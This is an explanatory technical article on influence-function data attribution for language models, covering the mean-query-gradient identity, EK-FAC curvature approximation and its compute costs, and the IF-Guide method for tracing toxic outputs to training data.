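# Attributing a behavior rate to training data with one averaged query gradient

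## What a query gradient is and why averages pass through an influence score

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a model behave as it does. One of its oldest tools is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation could change a fitted estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the tool into deep learning. In a neural network, each training example's influence score is the estimated change in some measured property of the model per unit of extra weight on that example during training.

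The measured property is often a single prediction, but the behaviors that worry developers of language models seldom show up in just one. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 prompts, gets harmful answers to 30 of them and wants to find the training examples responsible. She could delete one training example, retrain the model, test it on the same 100 prompts and repeat this for every example in the training set, but that would take far too much computation. Influence functions replace the retraining with the derivative of a single number, so she could run the attribution once for each prompt and average the scores that each training example receives. She can get exactly the same average scores from a single run by averaging the gradients of the 100 measurements first and attributing the result.

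Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attribution from a single test example drifts toward training examples that share its words, even when the target is a broader behavior such as sycophancy, which can be expressed in many ways. Averaging over varied prompts reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording. It does not reduce the effect of features all the prompts share, so attribution from 100 prompts in the same template can still favor training data in that template.

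### From extra weight to a score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. For a language model this is usually minus the log-probability of the example's text. Training on N examples seeks the parameters with the lowest average loss,

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

We write θ̂ for the minimum. The training gradient g of z is the list of slopes of L(z, θ) at θ̂, one per parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction.

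The other ingredient is the measurement function f, a number that depends on the parameters and whose change the developer wants to explain. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) defines the query gradient q for any such scalar measurement as the gradient of f with respect to θ at the trained parameters. The developer can use the log-probability of a particular harmful answer to each prompt as f, or the probability of giving any harmful answer, though the choice affects the scores. The count of 30 harmful answers in 100 is unsuitable because a count of sampled answers moves in jumps and has no useful slope.

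Now give z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum shifts to some θ(ε). The gradient of the new objective is zero there:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The left-hand term contributes H times dθ/dε. The other contributes g, along with a piece that still carries a factor of ε and so vanishes. What remains is H(dθ/dε) + g = 0, or

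dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

Extra weight on z therefore moves the parameters downhill on z's own loss, and moves them further in directions where the rest of the training data puts up little resistance. The chain rule turns this shift into a change in f:

influence score of z = −qᵀH⁻¹g.

A positive score means that more weight on z raises the measured quantity. Deleting z changes its weight by −1/N, so the predicted effect of deletion is the score times −1/N.

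Sign conventions differ between sources. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test point, so a positive score in their formula marks an example that makes the prediction worse. Heo and colleagues describe the effect of removing an example and write the product without the minus sign. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, also omit the minus sign, although they describe the effect of adding weight. Scores from the Heo and *TRAK* formulas need their signs reversed to match the convention used here.

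H⁻¹ is the hard part of the score to compute. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to store, let alone invert. But the score requires only the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹q, a vector of the same length as q. Since H is symmetric, the inverse can act on either the query gradient or the training gradient with the same result. Koh and Liang computed H⁻¹q once for a test point and then took its dot product with each training gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, kept to this order because a study typically has few measurements and very many training examples. They applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation to the curvature called EK-FAC.

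### The mean of the scores is the score of the mean

Take m queries with query gradients q₁, …, qₘ and a training example with gradient g. The mean of its m scores is

(1/m) Σⱼ (−qⱼᵀH⁻¹g) = −[(1/m) Σⱼ qⱼ]ᵀH⁻¹g = −q̄ᵀH⁻¹g,

where q̄ is the mean query gradient. The proof is only that the vector H⁻¹g is the same in every term of the sum and so comes out of it. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, write influence in both forms, once with the mean gradient inside the formula and once as an average of the contributions of separate validation examples.

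The mean of m measurement functions is itself a function of the parameters, and its gradient is the mean of their gradients. The average log-probability of a harmful answer over a fixed set of 100 prompts is therefore one measurement function with one query gradient, just like the log-probability of a single answer. Grosse and colleagues list the mean validation loss as an ordinary example of a measurement.

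A two-parameter model is enough to check the arithmetic. Let H = diag(4, 1), so the training loss is four times as curved along the first parameter as along the second. Three queries have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Two training examples have gradients a = (−4, 0) and b = (0, −2). The parameter shift −H⁻¹g is (1, 0) for a and (0, 2) for b. Each score is the dot product of a query gradient with one of these shifts.

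| Query gradient | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Mean of the three scores | 1 | 2 |
| Mean gradient (1, 1), scored directly | 1 | 2 |

The direct route needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product, H⁻¹(1, 1) = (¼, 1), instead of three. Its dot products with a and b are −1 and −2, and the minus sign in the formula makes them 1 and 2.

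In the same example, leaving out H⁻¹ would wrongly rank a above b, with scores of 4 and 2. The training gradient of a is longer, but it points in a direction where the loss has high curvature. Koh and Liang found a similar problem in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many of them were harmful.

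Their paper also contains an early use of an averaged target. They tried to raise a classifier's average loss on 30 photographs of one dog, and used the gradient of that average to alter a single training image. The change was too small to see, but it flipped the classifier's prediction on 16 of the 30 photographs.

The proof does not require H to be the true Hessian. For a neural network it strictly cannot be, because training stops short of a minimum and the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions. Heo and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature that is never negative, and λ is a small positive number that makes the sum invertible. The identity holds for this matrix and any other, as long as every query uses the same one. It can fail slightly when a numerical solver replaces the inverse.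 The steps taken by conjugate gradients, one of the two solvers Koh and Liang used, depend on the vector it is given, so if it stops early, the mean of the solutions differs from the solution for the mean by an amount on the order of the solver's error.

### How far the identity reaches

If some prompts matter more than others, a weighted sum of their query gradients gives the same weighted sum of their scores. A developer can also look for examples that raise harmful answers on one set of prompts without raising them on a control set, by subtracting the control set's mean gradient from the first set's before taking the product. In the example above, subtracting the second query's gradient from the first query's gives (2, −1). The resulting scores are 2 for a and −2 for b, which are the differences between the first two rows of the table.

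The combination of measurements can also be nonlinear. Let F be any differentiable function of the m measurements. By the chain rule, its gradient is Σⱼ (∂F/∂fⱼ)qⱼ, a weighted sum of query gradients whose weights depend on how the model currently behaves. For example, if F is the variance of the log-probability across prompts, each prompt's weight is proportional to its log-probability minus the average. A developer can therefore use one product to find which data make the model erratic from prompt to prompt. The combined gradient is the same size as a single query gradient. By the figures of Heo and colleagues, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB in half precision, and so does the mean of 100 such gradients.

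The identity fails when a nonlinear operation acts on the influence scores instead of on the measurements. For instance, taking a maximum over prompts gives each training example its highest score on any prompt. For example a, this is 2. An example c with the opposite gradient, (4, 0), has scores of −2, 0 and −1, so its maximum is 0. No single query gradient can reproduce both maxima, because any vector that gives a score of 2 to a must give −2 to c. In contrast, the highest log-probability among the prompts is a maximum over measurements, and except at ties, its gradient is the gradient of the prompt with the highest log-probability.

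Thresholding the scores also breaks the identity. Counting the queries on which each example has a positive score gives two for both a and b, but their mean scores differ by a factor of two.

The order of normalizing and averaging affects the scores. Scaling the three query gradients to unit length before averaging gives a mean of roughly (0.48, 0.63), which scores a at 0.48 and b at 1.26. Averaging first and scaling afterwards gives scores of 0.71 and 1.41. The ratio of b to a is about 2.6 in the first case and exactly 2 in the second, because the two orders weight the queries differently. Both still produce a single vector, so each training example needs only one product. Some normalizations lose this advantage. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) normalizes the scores of all training examples on each validation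 example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Once the standard deviations are known, the average of the normalized scores is a weighted sum of the original scores, up to a constant, but computing the standard deviations requires the separate scores that the mean gradient was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library that can reduce a set of queries to the mean or the sum of their gradients. The library's documentation page *Gradient Preprocessing* correctly warns that scaling gradients to unit length is nonlinear. It also calls it nonlinear to divide each coordinate by a factor taken from the optimizer's running statistics, which seems too strong. If the factors are the same for every query, the division is linear and commutes with the mean.

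Vitel and Chhabra point out that averaging influence scores lets opposing scores cancel and lets a few large ones dominate. They propose summing ranks, or letting each validation example vote for the training examples to discard, and report that these rules often beat averaging when they filter noisy training data and retrain. Their rules also pool over the network's layers and drop validation examples that the model gets wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from treating queries separately. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) offers some further evidence against averaging. Its selection procedure takes the best remaining training example for each query in turn. When the goal was to serve several tasks at once, taking turns among the tasks worked better than averaging the task-level scores. That goal requires coverage of every task, but cancellation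 is not a defect for a developer who wants to lower the average over her 100 prompts. A training example that raises harmful answers on half of the prompts and lowers them equally on the other half leaves that average unchanged.

### Exact algebra and approximate prediction

The mean of the influence scores exactly equals the score of the mean gradient, by algebra. If the developer removed data and retrained, the change in the average over her prompts would likewise equal the average of the changes, whatever the training process had done. But using the scores to predict those changes is an approximation, and it can be a poor one.

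One source of error is that influence scores also add up across training examples, while the actual effects of removing those examples may not. The predicted effect of removing 1,000 examples is the sum of 1,000 separate predictions. But removing a whole cluster of near-duplicates may have a large effect even when removing any one of them does not, because the rest still provide much the same information. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this on logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, deliberately choosing many similar examples, and retrained the model without each group. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions mostly understated the size of the effect, often by a lot.

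The derivation requires a single minimum, which logistic regression has but neural networks do not. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them dominated: retraining starts from fresh parameters while the derivative describes a move from the current ones, the damping term λ holds the parameters near where they are, and the network had not finished converging. The other two, the errors from linearizing and from solving the linear system, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The paper concludes that influence functions closely approximate the response to extra weight on an example when training also penalizes departures from the model's current predictions and weights. That may be good enough for finding suspicious data, but it differs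 from the effect of the retraining experiment the developer had in mind.

Quirke and colleagues measured the size of the shortfall in GPT-2, a small language model. They fine-tuned it 400 times on altered training data and correlated the measured outputs with the summed influence scores across 50 queries. EK-FAC influence reached an average rank correlation of 0.26. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run instead of relying on the curvature at its end, reached 0.98. Both methods are linear in the query gradient, so the difference comes entirely from how well each one estimates the data's effect on the parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

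Averaging over prompts can cancel errors specific to single prompts, but not an error in a training example's estimated parameter shift, −H⁻¹g, because every query uses the same shift. If the shift is wrong by some vector d, the mean score is wrong by q̄ᵀd, however many prompts went into q̄. Suppose the true curvature in the example were diag(4, 2), but the calculation used diag(4, 1). The shift for b should then be (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), so all three of its scores should be half as large and its mean should be 1. The means for a and b should therefore be equal, but the calculation makes b's twice as large as a's. Adding more prompts with the same mean gradient would not change this.

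Chance in the retraining behaves in much the same way. Two runs on identical data give different models if the initial parameters or the order of the data differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, note that all the queries share one training run, so its noise is correlated across them. They estimated the ratio of the variance from this noise to the variance from the choice of training data. The median ratio over queries was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for a small image classifier, where the noise affected the outputs more than the choice of data did. If a developer removes the top-scoring examples, retrains once and sees fewer harmful answers across all 100 prompts, the results share the noise of that one run, so they are not 100 independent confirmations. She has to train again to average out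 the noise.

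## EK-FAC influence functions: which costs a mean gradient removes

A mean query gradient saves the most when inverse-Hessian-vector products take up most of an attribution's compute, as they usually did until 2023. Koh and Liang ran an iterative solver separately for each test point, and the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to before 2023 were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to much larger models using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers had developed in 2018 to speed up training. With EK-FAC, each product takes so little compute that most of the compute goes to training gradients, and a mean query gradient needs as many of those as a single query does.

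### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector of inputs a by a matrix of weights W. Backpropagation works backward from the prediction to compute s, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient with respect to W is the outer product saᵀ. The entry for each weight is the product of that weight's input and the gradient with respect to its output. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but the 10,240 numbers in a and s fully describe its gradient on one token.

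The matrix to invert is G + λI, the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. For a language model, G equals the average outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself if the loss is a sum over tokens and the next tokens are sampled from the model's predictions rather than taken from the training text. This layer's block of G would contain about 280 trillion numbers.

EK-FAC shrinks it with two approximations. It ignores the entries of G that link different layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a block, it treats the inputs as statistically independent of the output gradients, so that the block splits into two factors:

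G(layer) ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, a large matrix that contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. The two factors hold only 71 million numbers. Their product is also easy to invert, because its inverse is the Kronecker product of their inverses. To apply the inverse to a query gradient, the developer reshapes the layer's part of the gradient into a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The steps so far make up K-FAC, an older method from 2015.

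The eigenvalue correction reduces some of the error from assuming independence. Each factor has eigenvectors, which are directions it stretches without turning, and eigenvalues, which are the amounts of stretch. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each pair of directions as the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. If a single weight's input and output gradient are both 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, each has a mean square of 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 4. But the weight's gradient is 4 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean square is 8. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each product of eigenvalues with the measured mean square of the gradient along that direction.

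A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent, but compute the corrected eigenvalues from each sequence's full gradient. They then add a damping term λ, set in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

Let U_A and U_S be the matrices of eigenvectors. Applying the damped inverse to V takes three operations:

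1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, V′ = U_SᵀVU_A.
2. Divide each entry of V′ by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying by U_S on the left and U_Aᵀ on the right.

Some of these refinements may matter little for ranking training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took next tokens from the training text instead of sampling them from the model. Grosse and colleagues avoid this shortcut because the resulting matrix has less favorable properties, but in a check on 500,000 sentences, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.998 and shared 97% of their top 60,000.

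The choice of layers is a separate approximation. Grosse and colleagues covered only the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. Kowal and colleagues mostly used the attention layers, which move information between tokens, after finding that these layers performed about as well and used much less memory. Neither choice captures influence that passes through the omitted layers.

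### Why the old solver was slow

Koh and Liang's preferred solver, LiSSA, makes no assumptions about the structure of G. It starts from r₀ = q and repeats

rⱼ = q + (I − α(G̃ + λI))rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of training data and α is a step size. If α is small enough, αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹q. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps.

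Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain dot product of gradients on small networks trained on tabular data and images, and on a language model with 810 million parameters. They tested each method against the penalized response that, according to Bae and colleagues, influence functions approximate, rather than against retraining. They correlated each method's scores for 500 training examples with this response and averaged over 10 measurements. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than the dot product on every task.

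EK-FAC was also faster by orders of magnitude, even counting the time to fit the curvature. But that comparison covered 10 measurements, and LiSSA needed a separate solve for each. If the developer wants only the average of the 10, LiSSA needs one solve and takes about a tenth of the time, while EK-FAC still has to fit the curvature, so the gap would be narrower.

### The cost account

Suppose a developer has Q queries, N training examples and a model with P parameters. The table compares using a mean query gradient with scoring every query separately, assuming she computes each training gradient only once in both cases.

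| Item | Separate scores | Mean query gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature fits | 1 | 1 |
| Query gradients | Q | Q |
| Inverse-Hessian-vector products | Q | 1 |
| Numbers stored for the queries | Q × P | P |
| Training gradients | N | N |
| Dot products | Q × N | N |

By a common rule of thumb, computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 3,000 per parameter for a training example of 512 tokens. A dot product takes two per parameter. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the rotations in one EK-FAC inverse-Hessian-vector product take about 41,000 operations per parameter, roughly as many as computing 13 training gradients.

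With 440 queries, the products together take as much compute as about 5,900 training gradients. For a training set of 5 million examples, that is about 0.1% of the compute for the training gradients and hardly worth saving. The products take more compute than all the training gradients if the developer is studying a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples. In both cases, the dot products add 29% to the compute for the training gradients. Using the mean query gradient removes nearly all of the compute for both the products and the dot products.

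The saving from averaging looks far larger if the alternative is to repeat the whole attribution for each prompt, computing all N training gradients Q times, but most of that saving comes from sharing the training gradients. A developer can share them without averaging if the query gradients fit in memory. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that scoring every token of 100,000 documents for one query, with a model of about a billion parameters, took about 16 hours on one older graphics processor (an NVIDIA V100). At that rate, 440 queries would take 293 days one at a time, while their mean would take about 16 hours plus the time to compute the query gradients.

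The 440 query gradients usually do not fit in memory together. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 4 GB, so 440 of them take 1.76 TB, while their mean takes 4 GB. The developer can compute the mean without storing all 440 by adding each gradient to a running total and then discarding it. Kowal and colleagues average their query gradients this way to save memory. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* likewise takes one gradient of the loss over a whole set of queries.

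After averaging, the curvature takes more memory than the query. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues take 5.25 times as much space as the weights. That would be about 21 GB for a billion parameters in layers of this shape. Grosse and colleagues had to split the blocks further for their largest models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated that describing the curvature of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters would take more than 300 billion numbers.

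Computing the training gradients was still the bottleneck for Ruis and colleagues, who fitted the curvature on 100,000 documents and scored 5 million. Grosse and colleagues estimated that searching a complete pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for the leading models of 2023.

For fine-tuning data, however, fitting the curvature can take more compute than the training gradients. Kowal and colleagues use 5,000 examples for the fit by default, and EK-FAC has to go through them at least twice, once for the factors and again for the corrected eigenvalues, so the fit takes more compute if the fine-tuning set is about that size. According to the documentation for Bergson, the open-source attribution library, EK-FAC attribution takes roughly as much compute as one to two training runs. Averaging the queries doesn't reduce the compute for the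 fit or the training gradients.

A developer can reduce the compute needed for training gradients by scoring fewer examples. Grosse and colleagues tried using TF-IDF, a standard search technique, to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with a query. They warn that this filter misses examples related to the query only by meaning, which are often the most interesting ones. The filter also suits an averaged behavior poorly, because separate candidate lists for 440 prompts could contain up to 4.4 million sequences, and a single list built from all the prompts' words would favor whatever vocabulary they share. Random sampling avoids this bias. For most of their queries, Grosse and colleagues estimated that about 5 million random sequences would contain at least as many highly influential ones as the filtered set.

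Libraries differ in how directly they support averaging query gradients. Kronfluence is an open-source EK-FAC library. The introductory example in its guide, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, fits the factors once and returns a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. Averaging the rows gives the right scores but saves no computation, because the library has already processed each query. A 2024 copy of the guide on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, suggests a different library, LogIX, to users with many queries. Bergson's *Gradient Collection* describes how to average the query gradients as the library computes them, which avoids storing them separately.

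In Bergson, averaging the query gradients saves less computation if the developer asks for cosine similarities instead of dot products. The library must then apply the inverse square root of the curvature matrix to the query gradient and every training gradient before scaling each to unit length. With N training gradients, even a single averaged query therefore requires N + 1 products instead of one.

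### Keeping a score for every query

Grosse and colleagues also found a way to keep separate scores without recomputing the training gradients for each query. They compress each query gradient after multiplying it by the inverse, hold the compressed versions in memory, and score every training gradient against all of them before discarding it. The compression works because a layer's gradient has low rank, so a product of two thin matrices can reproduce it. Each token contributes one outer product, so the rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query. EK-FAC's entry-by-entry division removes this limit, but in the 52-billion-parameter model, rank-32 approximations still gave almost the same scores as the full gradients.

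For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a rank-32 version of a query gradient takes 51 times less space. If the whole billion-parameter model consisted of such layers, the 440 query gradients would shrink from 1.76 TB to about 34 GB, which fits on one large GPU. The mean query gradient may not compress as well, because it sums outer products from all 440 queries and so can have a much higher rank. It takes only 4 GB uncompressed, so compression is unnecessary.

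Compression does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. Scoring a 512-token training example against one rank-32 query takes about 20 operations per parameter in this layer, even if the developer works token by token to keep the count down, compared with two for a full dot product. With 440 compressed queries, scoring would take almost three times as many operations as computing the training gradient. These counts are theoretical, and real running times also depend on how fast the hardware moves data, but they agree with what happened in practice. *Under the Influence* tested rank-32 batching on 16 pairs of queries and 500,000 sentences, then dropped it from a larger comparison because the computation it requires grows with the number of queries. Ruis and colleagues, who sped up the compression with an approximate algorithm, could hold no more than about 80 queries in memory.

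Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. A document that influenced one calculation of a slope tended to influence others too, even though the numbers differed. For the factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. The researchers concluded that the models had learned procedures for the mathematics, whereas they seemed to retrieve facts from particular documents. A mean over the 80 queries would have hidden this contrast, because it gives each document one score and cannot show whether that score comes from many questions or from one.

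Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, Grosse and colleagues can split an influence score into contributions from each layer, and also from each token of the training example. Both breakdowns work equally well with a mean query gradient. Ruis and colleagues adjust for answers of different lengths by dividing each query's scores by minus the log-probability of its answer. This adjustment also works with a mean gradient, because the developer knows that number before she starts on the training data and can divide each query's gradient by it before averaging.

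The mean query gradient is the better choice when the developer has settled on the prompts and their weights, wants to change the average, and has more queries than she can hold in memory. Separate scores are better while she is still exploring, because they let her see whether a few prompts dominate the average, try different weights, or compute a statistic that is nonlinear in the scores. If she has only the mean, she usually has to recompute the training gradients to try new weights. Those gradients do not depend on the query, so she could store them for reuse, and Heo and colleagues compress them for this purpose. Reading them back then becomes the bottleneck, taking around 96% of the query time according to *LoRIF* (2026).

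### When the products become expensive again

EK-FAC's cheap products are also biased, because its assumptions hold only approximately, and more computation does not bring them closer to the exact answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, return to iterative solving but use EK-FAC to speed it up. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer x and repeats the correction

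x ← x − α(E + λ′I)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)x − q],

where E is the EK-FAC approximation, λ′ is its damping and G̃ is a fresh estimate of G from a small batch. The expression in square brackets is the amount by which x fails to solve the equation. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, where LiSSA can need thousands.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores against retraining on random halves of the training data. ASTRA's scores had a correlation of around 0.5 with the measured outcomes in many settings, and averaging them over several separately trained models often raised it to 0.6. The gain was largest for an image classifier with convolution layers, for which EK-FAC makes extra assumptions: the correlation rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several models. The largest network tested was GPT-2, so the gain for current language models is uncertain.

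ASTRA shares the curvature fit across queries but needs a separate solve for each one. Wang and colleagues regard the solve as a small addition to the computation needed to search the training data. That is reasonable for one query, but less so for hundreds that share the same training gradients. Suppose a solve has 200 steps, and each step uses a batch of 64 sequences and takes as much computation as 64 training gradients. One solve then takes as much computation as 12,800 training gradients, and 440 solves take as much as 5.6 million, more than the gradients of a 5-million-example training set. Averaging the queries first reduces this to one solve, and the saving is larger when the developer uses more computation to make each solve accurate.

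Averaging first also gives the same answer if the developer stops the solver early. Unlike conjugate gradients, LiSSA and ASTRA with fixed step sizes perform the same linear operations for every query, as long as each solve uses the same sequence of batches. If each of the 440 solves drew its own batches, their random errors would partly cancel in the mean, which can't happen with a single solve. The developer would therefore do well to use some of the saved compute for larger batches or more steps. More steps also reduce the error from stopping early, which averaging does not. Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after J steps acts like extra damping of 1/(αJ), which mainly suppresses directions of low curvature, and they found that accurate scores depend heavily on those directions.

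Reusing stored solutions can also reduce the compute needed for repeated products. *Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) addresses the problem of estimating the effect of removing each of many subsets of the training data, as in cross-validation. The direct method adds up the training gradients in each subset and solves for the sum. Badó and Fenech instead group similar training gradients into clusters, solve once for each cluster's mean and store the results. For a new subset, they count how many of its examples fall in each cluster and add up the stored solutions in proportion to those counts.

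For 150 subsets of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the method cut the time from 32.1 to 2.1 hours for one network and from 75.0 to 5.4 hours for a larger one, ResNet-18. The rank correlations, presumably with the results of separate solves, were 0.94 for the smaller network and 0.75 for ResNet-18, which rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. The method loses accuracy when the gradients within a cluster differ too much or when the solves are imprecise.

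Badó and Fenech average over training examples instead of prompts. A developer with a single mean query gradient doesn't need their stored solutions, because she can score every training example with one product and add up the scores for any subset. But she could apply their idea of solving by group to her prompts. If she sorts the 440 prompts into 10 topics and computes a mean query gradient for each, she needs 10 products and 40 GB. She can then reweight the topics, for example to match how often users raise them, by taking a weighted sum of the 10 scores for each training example. The result is exact because she doesn't approximate any prompt's gradient. If she forms the 10 groups at random instead, she can use the spread of their scores to see how much a training example's rank depends on which prompts she chose.

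## IF-Guide: tracing toxicity with the mean gradient of toxic completions

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) traced toxic language to its training data using the mean query gradient of about 20,000 toxic completions. Averaging meant they needed only one inverse-Hessian-vector product, which they computed with EK-FAC. A plain mean worked poorly, and the method cut toxicity by a large factor only after they contrasted the toxic completions with ordinary ones, scored individual tokens instead of whole documents, and penalized the selected tokens during training.

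### A query set of borrowed completions

To build the query set, Coalson and colleagues first sampled completions from the model under study, but too few were toxic, and the toxic ones were too similar. They instead used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of prompts with existing completions, and kept the pairs with completions that the Detoxify classifier marked as toxic. Detoxify scores each text from 0 to 1, and the finished method counts completions above 0.75 as toxic and those below 0.25 as non-toxic. This leaves about 20,000 toxic pairs and 64,000 non-toxic ones.

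The measurement function is therefore the average log-probability that the model assigns to toxic text from another source, not the rate at which the model itself writes toxic text. If ḡ_tox is the mean query gradient over the toxic pairs, a training example with gradient g has the score −ḡ_toxᵀH⁻¹g. An earlier version of the paper by Coalson and colleagues omits the minus sign from its formulas for the averaged scores.

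### The first removal test

To test these scores, Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, on a billion tokens of web text from the OpenWebText collection. They scored every training example, removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

IF-Guide then sampled 25 short completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts not used as queries, and reported two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest Detoxify score among a prompt's 25 completions, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one completion that scores 0.5 or more. Toxicity probability is much higher than the behavior rate because one toxic completion in 25 is enough for a prompt to count. The original Pythia-160M had a toxicity probability of 56%, which would correspond to about 3% of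 completions being toxic if every prompt carried the same risk.

Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by 21% and reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%. Some of this damage may come simply from having half as much data, but the test included no model trained on a random half to check this.

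A much simpler approach did better. Using Detoxify to find toxic training examples and replacing them with clean text lowered the same model's toxicity probability from 56% to 30% and barely changed its perplexity.

### Subtracting what ordinary text shares

Coalson and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring documents often contained a lot of punctuation and common words such as "the". A toxic completion is also English prose, so training data that makes the model better at prose makes that completion more likely. Averaging the gradients keeps what all the completions share, which includes ordinary English as well as toxicity. The removal test alone cannot confirm this explanation, because toxic text might have been so widespread that the remaining half of the data taught the model much the same thing.

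There is independent evidence that gradients depend heavily on surface form. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared the resulting gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. The effect may be larger or smaller for toxic web text, because the study used short answers to questions and compared gradients without a curvature matrix.

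The remedy in IF-Guide is to subtract the mean gradient of the non-toxic completions, ḡ_safe:

score of z = −(ḡ_tox − ḡ_safe)ᵀH⁻¹g.

By linearity, one inverse-Hessian-vector product is still enough, so the only extra work is computing gradients for the 64,000 non-toxic pairs. If those pairs average 50 tokens, they total 3.2 million tokens, about 0.3% of the billion training tokens that a developer has to process anyway.

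Suppose a model has one parameter for ordinary prose and one for toxicity. The toxic mean gradient is (3, 1) and the non-toxic one is (3, 0). Extra weight on a bland document shifts the parameters by (2, 0), and extra weight on an abusive one shifts them by (1, 2). With the toxic mean alone, the bland document scores 6 and the abusive one 5, so the bland document ranks first. Subtracting the non-toxic mean from the toxic one leaves (0, 1), which gives the bland document a score of 0 and the abusive one a score of 2.

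The subtraction removes only what the two sets share equally. Coalson and colleagues did not match the sets by prompt, so any difference in topic or length between the toxic and non-toxic pairs remains after the subtraction. A training example can also get a high score by making the non-toxic completions less likely, even if it has no effect on the toxic ones.

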